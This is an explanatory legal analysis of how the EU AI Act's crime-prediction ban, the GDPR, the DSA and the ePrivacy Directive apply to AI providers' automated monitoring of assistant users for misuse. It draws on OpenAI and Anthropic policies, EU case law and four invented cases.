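# Does European Law Restrict Automated Misuse Monitoring of AI Assistant Users?

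## How AI providers monitor for misuse, and which European laws apply

In misuse monitoring, the company that offers an AI assistant (the provider) scans conversations and accounts for uses that are harmful or break its rules. AI assistants are programs, such as ChatGPT and Claude, that answer questions and carry out tasks in conversation. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which runs Claude, both monitor their users, largely with software, and publish descriptions of how they do it. The consequences for users range from a refused answer to a closed account or a report to the police.

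The European Union has no statute written specifically for misuse monitoring by AI providers, but four general laws bear on it: the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the ePrivacy Directive. How far they restrict a monitoring system depends on what it reads, what it infers about the user, whether an employee looks at the result, and what then happens to the user.

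### From message to sanction

Monitoring begins with software that scans conversations as they happen. Much of it consists of classifiers, models that sort text into categories such as "request for weapon instructions" or "harmless". According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the company's classifiers are versions of Claude, prompted or specially trained for the task. Several can run at once, each checking for one type of harm. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) also lists reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares the digital fingerprint of an uploaded file with those of known illegal files.

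These tools differ in how much they leave to judgement. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) records that the company sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for child abuse material, in the first half of 2026. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matches, which leave little to interpret. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for images nobody has catalogued yet, and its results are estimates. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* acknowledges that the company's detection can miss harmful content and flag harmless content by mistake.

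When a classifier detects possible misuse in a message or account, it raises an automated signal called a flag. A filter may then block the reply immediately. The assistant may also refuse without any filter, because both companies train their models to decline certain requests. A block is weak evidence of misuse by the user, and under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* it does not by itself indicate a violation.

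Past flags can also affect how providers treat a user later. When Anthropic's systems flag a chat as a violation, the company keeps the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven, according to its *How long do you store my data?*. Users who break the rules repeatedly may get "enhanced safety filters", which apply the same detection at a higher sensitivity until the users have gone some time with few or no violations. For businesses that connect their own software to Claude, Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeal* describes warnings triggered when violations across the whole account reach certain thresholds, but does not give the thresholds. OpenAI considers past and repeat violations when it chooses a sanction, according to its *Transparency & content moderation* (2026). None of these pages describes a single running score for each user, so "account score"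 is a simplification, but they do describe stored classification scores and measures that depend on repeat violations.

Some monitoring looks for patterns that no single message would show. To guard against misuse of Claude's ability to operate a computer, Anthropic uses software that summarises users' activity in layers and flags users who may be doing harm. OpenAI wrote in April 2026 that a message can look harmless alone while a pattern within a long conversation, or across several, suggests something worse. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates meant to detect these slowly emerging risks.

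On 30 October 2026 OpenAI attached a new consequence to them. When a user's recent chats show warning signs of possible violence, ChatGPT will respond more conservatively with information that could be misused, according to the company's post, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) quotes and summarises. Two people who ask the same question may therefore get different answers if one of them showed such signs in recent chats. OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems to be fixating on violence, and that the company may pause an account after several such endings. It expected to start introducing the safeguards within weeks.

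Two other limits in the same post have different triggers. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reported that ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking. Teenagers will also lose access to practical information about weapons and security systems, even if nothing they write suggests violent intent. OpenAI estimates who is a teenager from signals such as behaviour. The warning-signs limit is legally the most delicate of the three because it depends on a judgement about whether a particular user might be violent. OpenAI did not define "warning signs" and wrote that it was still working on how to recognise them reliably.

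In its April account, OpenAI described human assessment as the regular next step after a flag, in which trained staff read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour, then dismiss the flag, find a violation or escalate the case. On its moderation page, OpenAI says only that its team "may review flagged content". The same wording appears in the page's Italian-titled version, *Trasparenza e moderazione dei contenuti* (2026), last updated on 29 July. The two descriptions are compatible if some sanctions follow without review, as the automatic ending of chats plainly does. The published material does not establish whether accounts are also closed without review.

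Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, about 63,000 a day. Employees probably did not assess each case individually, though some cases may have required little judgment, since the company also bans people for using Claude from unsupported countries or breaching its terms of service. Banned users filed 398,000 appeals and won 42,000, roughly one in ten. These appeals do not show the error rate for all bans, because the great majority of banned users never appealed.

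The sanctions vary in severity. Anthropic may warn a user, slow or limit their access, or suspend or terminate their account. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* allow similar measures, from restricting content and features to ending the account. After a ban, OpenAI may also close the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones.

The most serious step a provider can take is a referral, a report about a user to the police or another authority. OpenAI first investigates cases with signs of serious real-world harm more deeply and rates the risk by structured criteria. It notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. The user need not have named a target, a means and a time, because OpenAI keeps its criteria flexible to cover plans that users reveal only in part. OpenAI reported more than 200 referrals for the third quarter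 of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison, as Rijo (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*.

### Four invented cases

The law treats these steps very differently, and four invented cases make the differences easier to see.

In the most ordinary case, Case A, a user asks in a single message how to make a weapon. The assistant refuses, and the provider takes no further action. It does not add to a score, send a warning or change the account.

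In Case B, a freelancer depends on the assistant for paid work. Over some months, the system flags several of the freelancer's messages, and each flag raises the account's score. When the score passes a threshold, the software closes the account without anyone at the company looking at the messages. Case B does not describe OpenAI's procedure, because OpenAI said in April that a human assessment comes before a ban. Anthropic lists repeated violations among its reasons for bans but does not say whether a person or software makes the final decision.

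Case C follows OpenAI's description of a referral quite closely. A user describes a plan to attack a named place on a named date. A classifier flags the chat, a reviewer reads it and takes the plan seriously, and the company tells the police.

In Case D, the user has committed no misconduct and asked for nothing unlawful, but a model infers from their mood and interests that they may become violent. The account then gets closer monitoring and stricter limits. This is profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate a person, here to predict what they might do.

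Whether OpenAI's new limits resemble Case D depends on what the company means by "warning signs", which it did not define in its October post. If the phrase means threats, or questions about how to hurt a particular person, OpenAI is reacting to something the user did. If it also covers a dark mood and a fascination with past shootings, the limits closely resemble Case D.

### The four laws

The AI Act, the GDPR and the DSA are regulations, which apply directly in every member state. The ePrivacy Directive takes effect through each state's own laws, so its enforcers and penalties vary by country.

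| Law | What it regulates | Who enforces it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | AI systems and models, by level of risk; Article 5 bans some practices outright | National market surveillance authorities; the European Commission's AI Office for general-purpose models | For banned practices, €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| GDPR | Use of personal data, including profiling and automated decisions | National data protection authorities | €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
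| Digital Services Act | Online intermediary services, including how they moderate content | National Digital Services Coordinators; the Commission for very large platforms and search engines | 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
| ePrivacy Directive | Confidentiality of electronic communications; storing or reading information on a user's device | Authorities chosen by each member state | No EU-wide maximum; national law sets the penalty |

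The AI Act's top fine applies to the practices banned by Article 5, including certain AI predictions that a person will commit a crime. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the same amounts for the bans on AI-made intimate images and child abuse material added on 2 December 2026, so the ceiling is still current. A company that also supplies a general-purpose model, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, faces a separate, lower ceiling of €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching its duties as a model provider. The Commission has been able to impose that fine since 2 August 2026, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The GDPR figure is the higher of the two tiers in Article 83 and covers processing without a lawful ground and breaches of users' rights, including the rules on automated decisions.

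Both companies serve European users through Irish subsidiaries, which usually makes the Irish Data Protection Commission the lead authority under the GDPR and the media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, the first point of contact under the DSA. Responsibility under the AI Act is less clear. An Irish bill of February 2026 divided responsibility for the Article 5 bans among several bodies and gave the data protection authority "certain parts" without specifying which, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank.

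EU bodies have also become more active. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026) writes that the AI Office now enforces the rules on banned practices as well as those on general-purpose models, but does not explain how the office shares that work with national authorities. Many member states were late in notifying the Commission of their single contact point for the Act, and only eight had done so by March 2026.

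A law listed in the table may not cover every conversation with an assistant. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, interpret the scope of the DSA differently. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT itself among the services it covers, along with its web search and the catalogue of user-built versions. Anthropic says that only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the DSA, and it reports only on those.

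Complying with one law does not excuse breaching another. Article 2(7) of the AI Act says that the Act does not affect the GDPR or the ePrivacy Directive, so a monitoring system that Article 5 does not ban may still lack a lawful ground for reading the messages. The Future of Privacy Forum raises the reverse case, in which a practice that Article 5 bans might satisfy one of the GDPR's exceptions for automated decisions, and leaves open which law would then prevail. The more natural answer is that both apply and the practice stays illegal, because an exception to the GDPR's own prohibition does not lift the AI Act's ban.

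### Who has the last word

Article 5 is worded briefly, and much legal commentary on it relies on the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices, published on 4 February 2025. The guidelines explain each ban and give examples of what it does and does not cover, but they do not bind courts. When the Commission published them, it acknowledged that authoritative interpretation of the Act belongs to the Court of Justice of the European Union, and that the Commission may revise the guidelines in light of the Court's rulings or enforcement by national authorities.

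A dispute over monitoring would typically reach the Court of Justice through a national court, for example after a user sues over a closed account or a provider contests a fine. If the outcome depends on what an EU law means, the national judge can refer the question to the Court of Justice, and a court whose judgment cannot be appealed must generally do so. The answer binds the judge who asked, and courts elsewhere in the Union follow it. Guidelines, by contrast, are not binding in this way. In *Expedia*, a 2012 competition case, the Court held that a Commission notice did not bind national competition authorities or courts. Courts are also not bound by the GDPR guidelines of the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the national data protection authorities.

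The Commission's guidelines still carry weight. A regulator applying a new ban will probably start from them, and a provider that followed them has a decent argument against a heavy fine, though no immunity if the Court later reads the ban more widely. A practice that the Commission considers banned may also turn out to be lawful. A year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum knew of no announced enforcement action under Article 5. That left the guidelines as the most detailed official reading of the article, still untested in court.

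## What the ban on predicting crime from profiling prohibits

Article 5(1)(d), the crime-prediction ban, is the AI Act rule closest to misuse monitoring. It forbids using AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence if the assessment is based solely on profiling or on the person's personality traits and characteristics. A provider that tries to work out which of its users might become violent is doing something at least similar.

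The ban grew out of a dispute about policing. According to Fair Trials' *Partial ban on predictive policing included in final EU AI Act*, the criminal justice group had campaigned against predictive systems in policing since 2021, with more than 50 other organisations. The negotiators left systems that predict crime by area out of the ban, and the group expected caveats in the text to narrow it further. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the 2026 amendments to Article 5 left it in force.

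Recital 42, in the Act's preamble, bases the ban on the principle that the law should judge people on what they actually do, not on behaviour that an AI predicts from their profile or characteristics. Its examples of such characteristics include nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt and type of car. A provider knows its users mostly through what they write, so how far the ban covers misuse monitoring depends largely on whether writing counts as conduct or only as evidence of character.

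### Three conditions

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) break the ban down into three conditions, and a practice is illegal only if it meets all of them:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service for this specific purpose, or uses it.
2. The system assesses or predicts the risk that a natural person (a human being, not a company) will commit a criminal offence.
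3. The assessment rests solely on profiling the person, on assessing their personality traits and characteristics, or on both.

A provider that runs a classifier over its users' chats is using an AI system, so the condition about use is usually met. Hash-matching probably doesn't count as AI under the Act.

The ban is also limited to criminal offences, and much of what providers look for is not a crime. The Commission leaves even administrative offences outside the ban. A model that predicts which users will resell access to their accounts, or log in from an unsupported country, predicts breaches of the provider's rules. Article 5(1)(d) does not cover such predictions unless the breach is also a crime. National law often determines what is criminal, but "criminal offence" has its own meaning in EU law, and the Court of Justice can depart from the national classification.

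Paragraph 191 of the Commission's guidelines defines predictions to include both forecasts of future crimes and assessments that someone may be committing one now, including through an attempt or preparatory activities. This largely rules out the argument that a provider predicts nothing if it only spots people who are currently planning a crime. A judgement that a user is gathering materials for a bomb can fall under the ban, just as a forecast that the user will one day want to build one can. Completed offences are different. The Commission observes in a footnote that Recital 42 refers to offending in the present tense, not the past. If a hash match shows that a user has uploaded a known child abuse image, the software has detected an offence rather than predicted one.

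### Judging a message and judging a person

The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which in Article 4(4) covers "any form of automated processing of personal data" that uses the data "to evaluate certain personal aspects relating to a natural person". Examples include analysing or predicting someone's work performance, economic situation, health, preferences, interests, reliability, behaviour, location or movements.

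The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which concern a different part of the Act, split this definition into three elements: the processing must be automated, it must use personal data, and its purpose must be to evaluate personal aspects of a human being. Misuse monitoring is automated, and it nearly always uses personal data because the chats belong to an identifiable account holder. Only the purpose is open to argument. In the Commission's view, an evaluation always includes some prediction, assessment or judgement about the person, so simply sorting people by age, sex or height does not necessarily qualify.

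A classifier that checks whether a text asks for weapon instructions could give the same result whoever typed it, whereas a model that estimates whether the writer is likely to hurt someone assesses the person. The Commission makes a similar distinction in the police examples in its draft. Software that detects raised arms or a fighting stance in a video feed looks for potentially unlawful behaviour, and the Commission does not generally class it as high-risk. Software that reads online posts, sorts users by sentiment, posting patterns and networks, and flags possible extremists profiles those users. A bank that searches for suspicious transaction patterns to detect money laundering need not profile anyone, but it may begin to do so once it combines those patterns with personal data to build profiles of individual customers.

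Misuse monitoring can also become profiling gradually. Labelling a single message "harmful intent" is already a judgement about the person who wrote it. If the provider then adds up the flags on an account over several months, the total is almost certainly profiling, because it describes the user's behaviour or reliability, both of which Article 4(4) names.

A system can also profile someone using a pattern it learned from data about other people. The Commission calls this group profiling. For example, a developer builds a profile of terrorists from data on past crimes, and the software applies that profile to an individual. A model trained on the chats of people who later turned violent would profile each new user it assessed in the same way.

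The ban lists personality traits and characteristics separately from profiling, partly to cover cases where profiling in the GDPR sense cannot be established. The Commission acknowledges that these traits have no agreed taxonomy and treats them as a broad category. A provider would therefore gain little by arguing that an inference about a user's temperament is not profiling.

### What "solely" leaves open

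The ban applies only if a crime prediction rests *solely* on the profile or the traits, and most of the disagreement about misuse monitoring is about the word "solely". A system can avoid the ban by taking other things into account, but to prevent evasion, the Commission adds in paragraph 202 that these must be "real, substantial and meaningful". A police force that predicts crime from nationality, for example, cannot make its system lawful by adding one trivial field to the database.

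In Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act, "solely" refers to what the assessment is based on, whereas in Article 22 GDPR it refers to whether a human took part in the decision. A prediction drawn only from a user's personality therefore does not fall outside Article 5(1)(d) merely because an employee signs off on it.

Three of the Commission's examples show what it has in mind, although it hedges each of them with a word such as "normally" or "likely":

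- A law enforcement authority predicts terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status.
- A tax authority searches for future tax criminals using double nationality, place of birth, number of children and opaque inferred variables, which the Commission calls "non-objective and hard to verify".
- A police department scores children for "future violent and property offending" on the basis of their relationships, so that a child's risk can rise because a sibling or friend has a high score.

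The Commission reads the ban on predictions "based solely on profiling" more narrowly than its literal wording. The GDPR's definition of profiling includes evaluating a person's behaviour, so read literally, the ban could cover even a prediction drawn from a hundred explicit threats. The Commission's 2026 draft gives the example of software that helps the police look for suspects when a child goes missing, by analysing the movements and earlier offences of registered sex offenders nearby. The Commission considers this profiling, but says the assessment does not rest solely on profiling because past criminal behaviour and other verifiable facts also support it.

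This narrower reading fits Recital 42 better, because a rule meant to ensure that people are judged on their actual behaviour would make little sense if it prevented such judgments. But the reading works only if we can distinguish facts about behaviour from guesses about character.

### AI that supports a human assessment

The last clause of Article 5(1)(d) exempts AI that supports a human assessment of a person's involvement in a criminal activity, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. A human must therefore make the assessment. According to the Commission, the exemption typically applies when there is already a reasonable suspicion against the person.

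This exclusion offers legal certainty to those who fall within it. The Commission also stresses that a system outside the exclusion may still be lawful if its predictions do not rest solely on profiling.

As the Future of Privacy Forum points out, neither the Act nor the guidelines define "objective and verifiable facts", so readers have to infer the meaning from the examples. The think tank also writes that systems within the exclusion become high-risk AI systems. The Commission's own text limits this to systems that law enforcement authorities use or that others use on their behalf. The people overseeing those systems need the competence, training and authority to question the output, and must watch for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

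### Are a user's messages facts of this kind?

A provider that wants to keep its monitoring outside the ban will argue that it relies on what users wrote and not on who they are. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Writing a message is something the user did, so it is actual behaviour in the sense of Recital 42.
2. The message is objective, because the words in the provider's log do not depend on anyone's opinion of the user.
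3. It is verifiable, because a second person can open the log and read the same words.
4. A message that sets out a plan for a crime, or asks for the means to carry one out, is directly linked to a criminal activity.
5. A prediction based on such a message is therefore based on objective and verifiable facts, and not solely on profiling.

An example in paragraph 214 of the guidelines best supports this. The police suspect two people of preparing an armed robbery, based on several facts, such as the suspects' verifiable participation and dialogues in dark-web chat groups for buying arms. An AI system then supports the investigation by combining predictions about places with number-plate records of the suspects' vehicles. The Commission considers this lawful under Article 5(1)(d), and it treats written conversations as facts linked to a crime.

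The comparison is imperfect. People in those chat groups were there to buy weapons, so the talk could be part of the preparation itself, whereas a chat with an AI assistant involves no seller or accomplice and may lead nowhere. The police also had other facts, and the AI in the example did not read the chats to find suspects, since the police had already identified them. The example still supports the more modest point that someone's own words can be objective and verifiable.

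The harder cases are messages that people write without meaning them. A novelist asks how a character would get a rifle past security. A researcher pastes in an extremist manifesto and asks for a summary. Someone announces, in a role play or as a joke about their office, that they will kill everyone on Friday. In each case the log proves that the user wrote the words, but not that anyone is planning a crime. The premises about conduct, objectivity and verifiability still hold, but the fourth premise fails, or at least nobody can tell from the message alone whether it holds.

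Context can sometimes show whether a message is part of a story or a real plan. Earlier messages may set up the story, or the user may later ask about the opening hours of a real building and the price of a real gun. A reviewer who reads the whole exchange can therefore establish a link to a crime that could not be established from one line. The reviewer may also need to check who wrote the messages, because several people can share an account.

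The classifier's output does not support the argument, because a score of 0.9 for violent intent is an inference about the message. A provider that keeps the score but never looks at the text has not verified anything. The argument is therefore strong for an explicit plan with real-world details, and much weaker for an isolated sentence that a classifier flagged.

### When the software goes first

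The word "already" also makes the exclusion harder to apply to misuse monitoring. In the robbery example, the police had suspects before they used the AI, but in misuse monitoring, usually nobody suspects the user until a classifier flags them. At that moment, there is no human assessment for the AI to support.

On a strict reading, this rules out the exclusion. The grammar of the clause favours that reading, because it is the human assessment that must "already" be based on facts. A looser reading requires only that the facts exist independently of the AI's prediction and that a person then bases their own judgement on them. Recital 42 gives the looser reading some support, because it refers to a reasonable suspicion based on objective verifiable facts and to a human assessment of it, without saying that the human assessment must come before the software is used.

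The Commission seems to accept the looser reading. Another of its examples in paragraph 214 is AI that categorises suspicious and dangerous behaviour in a crowd, suggesting that someone is preparing a crime. The software makes the first assessment, but the Commission still places the system outside the ban because the assessment rests on the person's threatening behaviour and a human reviews it before anyone acts. A message describing an attack is arguably the written equivalent. However, the example is hard to reconcile with the word "already", and the Court of Justice might not follow it. If the Court preferred the strict reading, a provider could no longer count on the exclusion, but it could still argue that a flag raised by an explicit plan does not rest *solely* on profiling.

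EU judges have already examined a system that works in this order, under a different law. In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) ruled in June 2022 on a Belgian challenge to the screening of air passengers. An EU directive requires airlines to send booking data to a national unit, whose software compares the data with police databases and preset criteria to find people whom nobody suspected before. Staff then review each hit. In 2018 and 2019, they found that the software had been wrong about at least five out of every six people it identified.

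The Court upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly. It required that:

- staff review every hit individually before the unit passes it to the police, and hold it back if they find nothing that could give rise to a reasonable suspicion;
- reviewers work from clear rules and objective criteria that help them recognise false positives and discriminatory results;
- the unit document its processing, including the human review, and the authorities give preference to the reviewer's result over the software's where appropriate;
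- the people affected be able to understand how the criteria work, so that they can decide whether to go to court;
- the court, and except where state security is at risk the person affected, be able to examine the grounds and evidence for the decision.

The screening criteria had to take account of both incriminating and exonerating circumstances. They could draw on specific features of how people actually behave when preparing and taking a flight, but never on race, political opinions, religion or health, even indirectly. *Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions* (Biltgen, 2024) traces the requirement for human review to an earlier judgment on communications metadata, *La Quadrature du Net* (2020). In that case, the Court required any positive result to be re-examined individually by non-automated means before an authority took a measure against the person.

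The Commission believes that this case law "may also be relevant" to the human assessment in Article 5(1)(d). The case law is a reasonable guide, particularly because the Court insisted on a review that can overturn the automated result. But the judgment concerns public authorities and the wording of the passenger directive, so it does not directly determine how a provider must review flags.

The ban also does not prohibit machine learning in misuse monitoring. The Commission describes the passenger system as "an advanced AI system", which is hard to reconcile with the Court's decision. The directive requires "pre-determined" criteria, and the Court held that this excludes self-learning systems able to change their criteria without human intervention or review. The AI Act contains no such requirement. The Court's other reason, that individual review may become pointless if nobody can discover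 why a program produced a hit, is more relevant to misuse monitoring. A reviewer can read a flagged message and reach an independent view, however opaque the classifier, but a risk score based on months of conversation may leave no specific passage to check.

### The four cases

Suppose for now that the ban covers a private provider acting on its own account, which is itself uncertain.

Case A, the single request for weapon instructions, falls outside the ban. The assistant refuses because of what the message asks for. The provider does not assess whether the user will commit a crime and keeps no score that it could use to do so later. If the refusal did imply suspicion, that suspicion would be based on the request, not on the user's character.

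In Case B, the freelancer's rising score is probably profiling, since it evaluates their behaviour over months. The ban does not apply if the score counts breaches of the usage policy, many of which are not crimes. If the provider designed the score to estimate how likely the freelancer is to commit fraud, it does predict crime, and whether the ban applies depends on whether that prediction is based solely on profiling.

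The provider in Case B cannot use the exclusion for human assessments, because no human assessed anything. It can still argue that the flagged messages are real conduct and therefore "real, substantial and meaningful" elements. That argument is decent if the messages themselves contain evidence of fraud, but poor if the score merely adds up a classifier's mistakes. Case B probably falls outside the crime-prediction ban. The account closure raises more serious questions under the GDPR's rules on automated decisions.

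Case C, the planned attack, clearly involves predicting a crime, but it is easier to defend than Case B. The plan is in writing, the place and date can be checked, and a reviewer has read the chat and taken it seriously before the company calls the police. The flag came first, so the company would not qualify for the exclusion under the strict reading of "already". But only a very wide reading of "solely" would treat the prediction as based only on the user's profile. The reviewer still needs to have considered whether the plan is part of a story or a game.

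Case D comes closest to what the ban describes. Inferring future violence from mood and interests is profiling on any reading, and it also assesses personality traits. The user has asked for nothing unlawful, so no fact could be directly linked to criminal activity. Adding a reviewer would not fix this, because the reviewer would have only the same mood and interests to look at. The ban applies to the assessment whatever the provider does next, even if that is only closer monitoring and stricter limits. In the Commission's similar example of the children with risk scores, the scores led to registration, extra monitoring and referrals to youth services, and the Commission thought the system was likely to be illegal.

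Case D is still the hardest of the four, partly because the user's messages are both conduct and evidence of character. Anyone with access to the log can verify that a user writes every night about past school shootings. But this isn't directly linked to a crime, since an interest in shootings is lawful and many people who have it are students, journalists or simply frightened. A provider could argue that it is looking for users in crisis, who may be more likely to harm themselves, rather than predicting crime. That would be a good argument if the model were built for that purpose, but it is less convincing if the provider responds by withholding information about weapons. The example of the children's "violent and property offending" also suggests that a prediction doesn't have to name a particular crime to fall under the ban.

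The Commission's position is also unclear. Its 2026 draft lists software that flags possible extremists from the sentiment and patterns of their posts as a high-risk system for law enforcement, which implies that the police may use it under strict conditions. Like the model in Case D, that software assesses people by how they write and what interests them. The Commission explains why the example is not social scoring, which Article 5 bans separately, but not why the crime-prediction ban does not cover it. Perhaps the Commission regards extremist affiliation as something other than a future offence, or assumes that the police have further facts. The draft also states that a system meeting all the conditions of an Article 5 ban remains prohibited, so the listing does not settle whether the model in Case D is banned. On balance, Case D appears to meet the material conditions of the ban as long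 as the model uses only mood and interests.

The answer could change if the same user also asked when a particular school lets its pupils out. A parent might ask this innocently, but it is alarming after weeks of messages about shootings. The provider would have to decide whether the question is a substantial fact about a possible crime, or whether the prediction is still based almost entirely on the user's mood.

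## Whether the ban reaches private AI companies

Article 5(1)(d) forbids a practice without specifying who the ban applies to. Most of the official examples involve police forces, tax offices, customs authorities or courts, and none involves an AI assistant. In Case D, a model infers from a user's mood and interests that they may become violent. Whether the ban applies to that case depends largely on whether it covers private providers.

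In paragraphs 207 to 211 of its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission accepts that private companies can fall under the ban. It reasons that the wording is not limited to law enforcement authorities, and that such a limit would let a police force avoid the ban by hiring a company to run the system. But it expects the ban to cover private companies only "in some cases".

### Three ways into the ban and one way out

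The European Commission describes three situations in which the ban may apply to a private company:

- A law gives the company public powers to prevent, investigate, detect or prosecute crime, or to carry out criminal penalties.
- A law enforcement authority asks the company, in a particular case, to act on its behalf and predict which individuals may offend.
- The company has a legal obligation to assess the risk that people will commit specific offences, and needs the prediction to comply.

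In the Commission's hypothetical example, police ask a company that sells crime-analysis software to search national registers, bank transactions, communications and location data for potential human traffickers.

The Commission uses banks as an example of companies acting under a legal obligation. EU law against money laundering requires banks to screen and profile their customers, so the ban can apply to a bank's AI even though the bank is a private business dealing with its own clients. The system stays outside the ban if a human checks its predictions and it uses only the data specified in the anti-money-laundering rules. The Commission regards that data as objective and verifiable.

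The provider of an AI assistant is normally in none of these situations. It has no public powers and usually scans chats by choice. The Digital Services Act obliges hosting services to report certain suspected crimes, but reporting a suspicion is different from having to predict who will offend.

Under paragraph 210, the ban does not apply when a company profiles customers for its "regular business operations and safety", or to protect its finances, without aiming to predict that a customer will commit a specific criminal offence. Paragraph 211 restates this exception for companies that act in the ordinary course of business to protect their own private interests, provided the link to crime is "purely accidental and secondary".

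Much misuse monitoring fits this description well. A provider that looks for resold accounts or stolen payment cards is protecting its business, even if some of the people it catches are criminals. The description fits less well when the provider looks for users who may attack a school, because it is then mainly protecting other people. An attack planned with its product would also hurt its business through lawsuits and bad publicity, but the provider has that business interest only because the crime might happen.

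The guidelines do not clearly address a company that predicts crime on purpose but is in none of the three situations. The Commission introduces the situations with "in particular" and "furthermore", which do not suggest a closed list, and paragraph 210 excludes from the ban only companies without that purpose. The narrow, broad and intermediate readings of the ban differ mainly in how they treat such a company.

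### Why the high-risk category usually means the police

A system that the ban does not cover may still count as high-risk, in which case the Act allows it subject to requirements such as human oversight. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include AI that assesses the risk of a person offending or reoffending, if the assessment is not based solely on profiling (point 6(d)). In its 2026 draft, the European Commission gives the examples of risk scores for young suspects in police custody and tools that help probation officers, prisons or criminal courts judge whether someone will reoffend.

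Point 6(d) applies only to systems intended for use by law enforcement authorities, by others on their behalf, or by EU bodies that support them. OpenAI and Anthropic are not law enforcement authorities under Article 3(45), which covers public authorities responsible for dealing with crime and other bodies to which national law has given public powers for that purpose.

A company could still act on behalf of the police, but the European Commission interprets "on behalf of" narrowly in the draft. The police must have delegated an activity to the company or requested its support in specific cases. A company that acts voluntarily, or because a law obliges it to, acts on its own behalf. For example, the Commission does not consider an accounting firm's AI system high-risk under point 6 if the firm uses it to meet its duty under EU law to detect money laundering.

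According to the 2025 guidelines, a legal duty to look for money launderers can bring a company under the ban, but according to the 2026 draft, that duty does not bring it into the high-risk category. A police system that predicts crime is therefore either banned or high-risk, whereas a private system that falls outside the ban normally carries no duties under point 6.

The high-risk category for emotion recognition does not cover Case D either, because the Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as facial images. The model in Case D analyses what the user writes.

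The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the deadline for Annex III systems has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so even the police do not have to meet the high-risk duties until then.

### The narrow reading

On the narrow reading, the ban in practice applies to private companies only in the three situations, so a provider that monitors users on its own initiative is outside it. This is the most natural reading of paragraph 211, and it carries the Commission's authority.

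The history of the ban supports the reading that it does not cover private AI companies acting on their own behalf. The campaign that led to Article 5(1)(d) was about policing, and Recital 42 links the ban to the presumption of innocence, which mainly protects people against the state. Police can arrest someone because of a prediction, whereas a provider can close an account or report the user to an authority that must then make its own decision.

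The narrow reading also keeps the ban from reaching ordinary fraud checks. Shops, insurers and payment companies all try to work out which customers might defraud them. If the ban covered every private company, each of them would risk a fine of up to 7% of turnover, however useful the prediction or mild the response. Point 6(d) suggests instead that the Act bans the worst kinds of crime prediction by police, regulates other crime prediction by police, and leaves private companies to data protection law.

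The Future of Privacy Forum largely follows the Commission. Its section on private companies lists the same situations, including the bank. Elsewhere, it describes the ban as applying to law enforcement authorities, those acting on their behalf and the EU bodies that support them, which would exclude even the bank. But the think tank is explaining the guidelines and does not defend this narrow reading against other readings.

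The narrow reading is weakest on the word "accidental". The connection with crime is neither accidental nor secondary if a company trains a model to find future attackers, names it for that task and measures its success by how many it finds.

### The broad reading

On the broad reading, the ban applies to anyone who uses AI to predict crime from profiling alone. The wording favours this reading because Article 5(1)(d) does not limit the ban to the police, whereas the legislators expressly limited other rules to law enforcement. Article 5(1)(h) restricts live facial recognition and similar techniques in public places when the purpose is law enforcement, and point 6(d) refers to use by or on behalf of law enforcement authorities.

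Article 5(1)(c), which bans certain uses of social scores, names no type of actor, and the European Commission applies it to both public and private users of such systems. It is not obvious why the next provision of the same article, which also names no type of actor, should be read more narrowly.

The Commission also claims that the wording of Article 5(1)(d) focuses on assessments relating "specifically and exclusively" to criminal offences. The article does not contain the word "exclusively", and its phrase "for this specific purpose" applies to putting a system into service, not to using one. The article also does not require a prediction about a *specific* offence, and the Commission's own example of the children with risk scores does not involve one.

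The ban is meant to stop people being judged on predicted behaviour, and someone whom a model wrongly marks as a future killer has been judged that way whoever ran the model. If a private provider reports the user to the police, the user may still face a police investigation. The European Commission accepts in paragraph 220 that the Act protects people before a formal criminal investigation begins, including against predictions by private companies that fall within the ban.

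The law firm Paul, Weiss, in *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, says the Commission wants all the Article 5 bans read broadly and in a way that prevents circumvention. That general principle is not an argument that misuse monitoring is illegal. Neither the Commission nor the Future of Privacy Forum defends a reading broad enough to prohibit it, and the Fair Trials campaign concerned policing and criminal justice, not companies that assess their own users.

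Defenders of the broad reading can answer the worry about shops and insurers by pointing to the word "solely". A system that flags a customer because of a forged invoice relies on something the customer did, so it would not be banned even if the ban covered the company. This is a good answer for clear cases, but many businesses would still have to show that their fraud models contain enough hard facts. That is a heavy burden to derive from an article that the Commission interprets differently.

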